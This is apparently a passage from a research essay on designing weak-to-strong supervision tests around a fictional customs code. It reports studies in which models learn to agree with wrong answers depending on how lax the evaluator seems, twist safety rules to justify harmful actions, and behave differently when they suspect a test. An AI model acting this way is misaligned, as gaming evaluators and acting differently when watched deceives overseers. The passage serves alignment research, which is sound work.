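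Telling the student about the supervisor's weakness may help too. Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, but rewarded it for agreeing even when the user was wrong. In one version, each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the prompt later described a strict evaluator, this model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such statements. The benefit was unreliable, with little improvement in three of the nine training runs. For the customs code, the equivalent would be a note that the supervisor hasn't read every chapter.

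*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, so experimenters choosing between two equally accurate supervisors shouldn't assume that they teach equally well.

### Priors that no invented system removes

Developers train chat models to work out what a user probably wants, and this habit carries over to any task with instructions in a familiar language. A student that reads "apply the customs code" may treat labels that contradict the code as slips only because chat training rewarded that reading. Burns and colleagues avoided most of this by using models that had only been pretrained. Running the customs test on both the pretrained and chat versions of a model would suggest how much the habit contributes. But if the aim is to learn how a finished assistant behaves, the habit is part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

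Models also learn general ideas about what rules are for, so if the exception let medicines in free, a student could guess it without having learned the code. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for applying content policies, warns of the same problem with vague instructions. Given a policy such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", a model can succeed by relying on common ideas of what is offensive. The developers therefore rewrote each policy until people applying it agreed at least 90% of the time.

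Even an exception that looks arbitrary may match something the model has read. Real border rules restrict untreated wooden packaging because it can carry pests, so a student might assume that wooden crates need stricter treatment. It would then charge duty on all of them, which is right for light goods and wrong for heavy ones, and could still score about 50% on the exception items. Scoring the light and heavy crates separately would reveal the assumption.

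Leaving out a rule's purpose can make a model more likely to misapply it. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B twisted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases when it had learned only the rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed, and 2% when they came with explanations of why they existed. A student taught why the exception exists may therefore apply it more reliably, but it will also be harder to tell whether the student is following the code or reasoning from the purpose.

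Finally, a fictional country with a strange customs code looks like a test, and models often notice when they are being tested. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, the same model agreed with wrong answers more or less often depending on how the prompt described the evaluator. That model had been trained on such descriptions, so the result doesn't show that a model would change its behaviour unprompted. But a student model that suspects a test might follow the written code carefully because someone is likely to check, and copy its supervisor in ordinary work. Presenting some items as routine paperwork would make the test less obvious, though a set of labels that always breaks the same written rule may still look like a trap.
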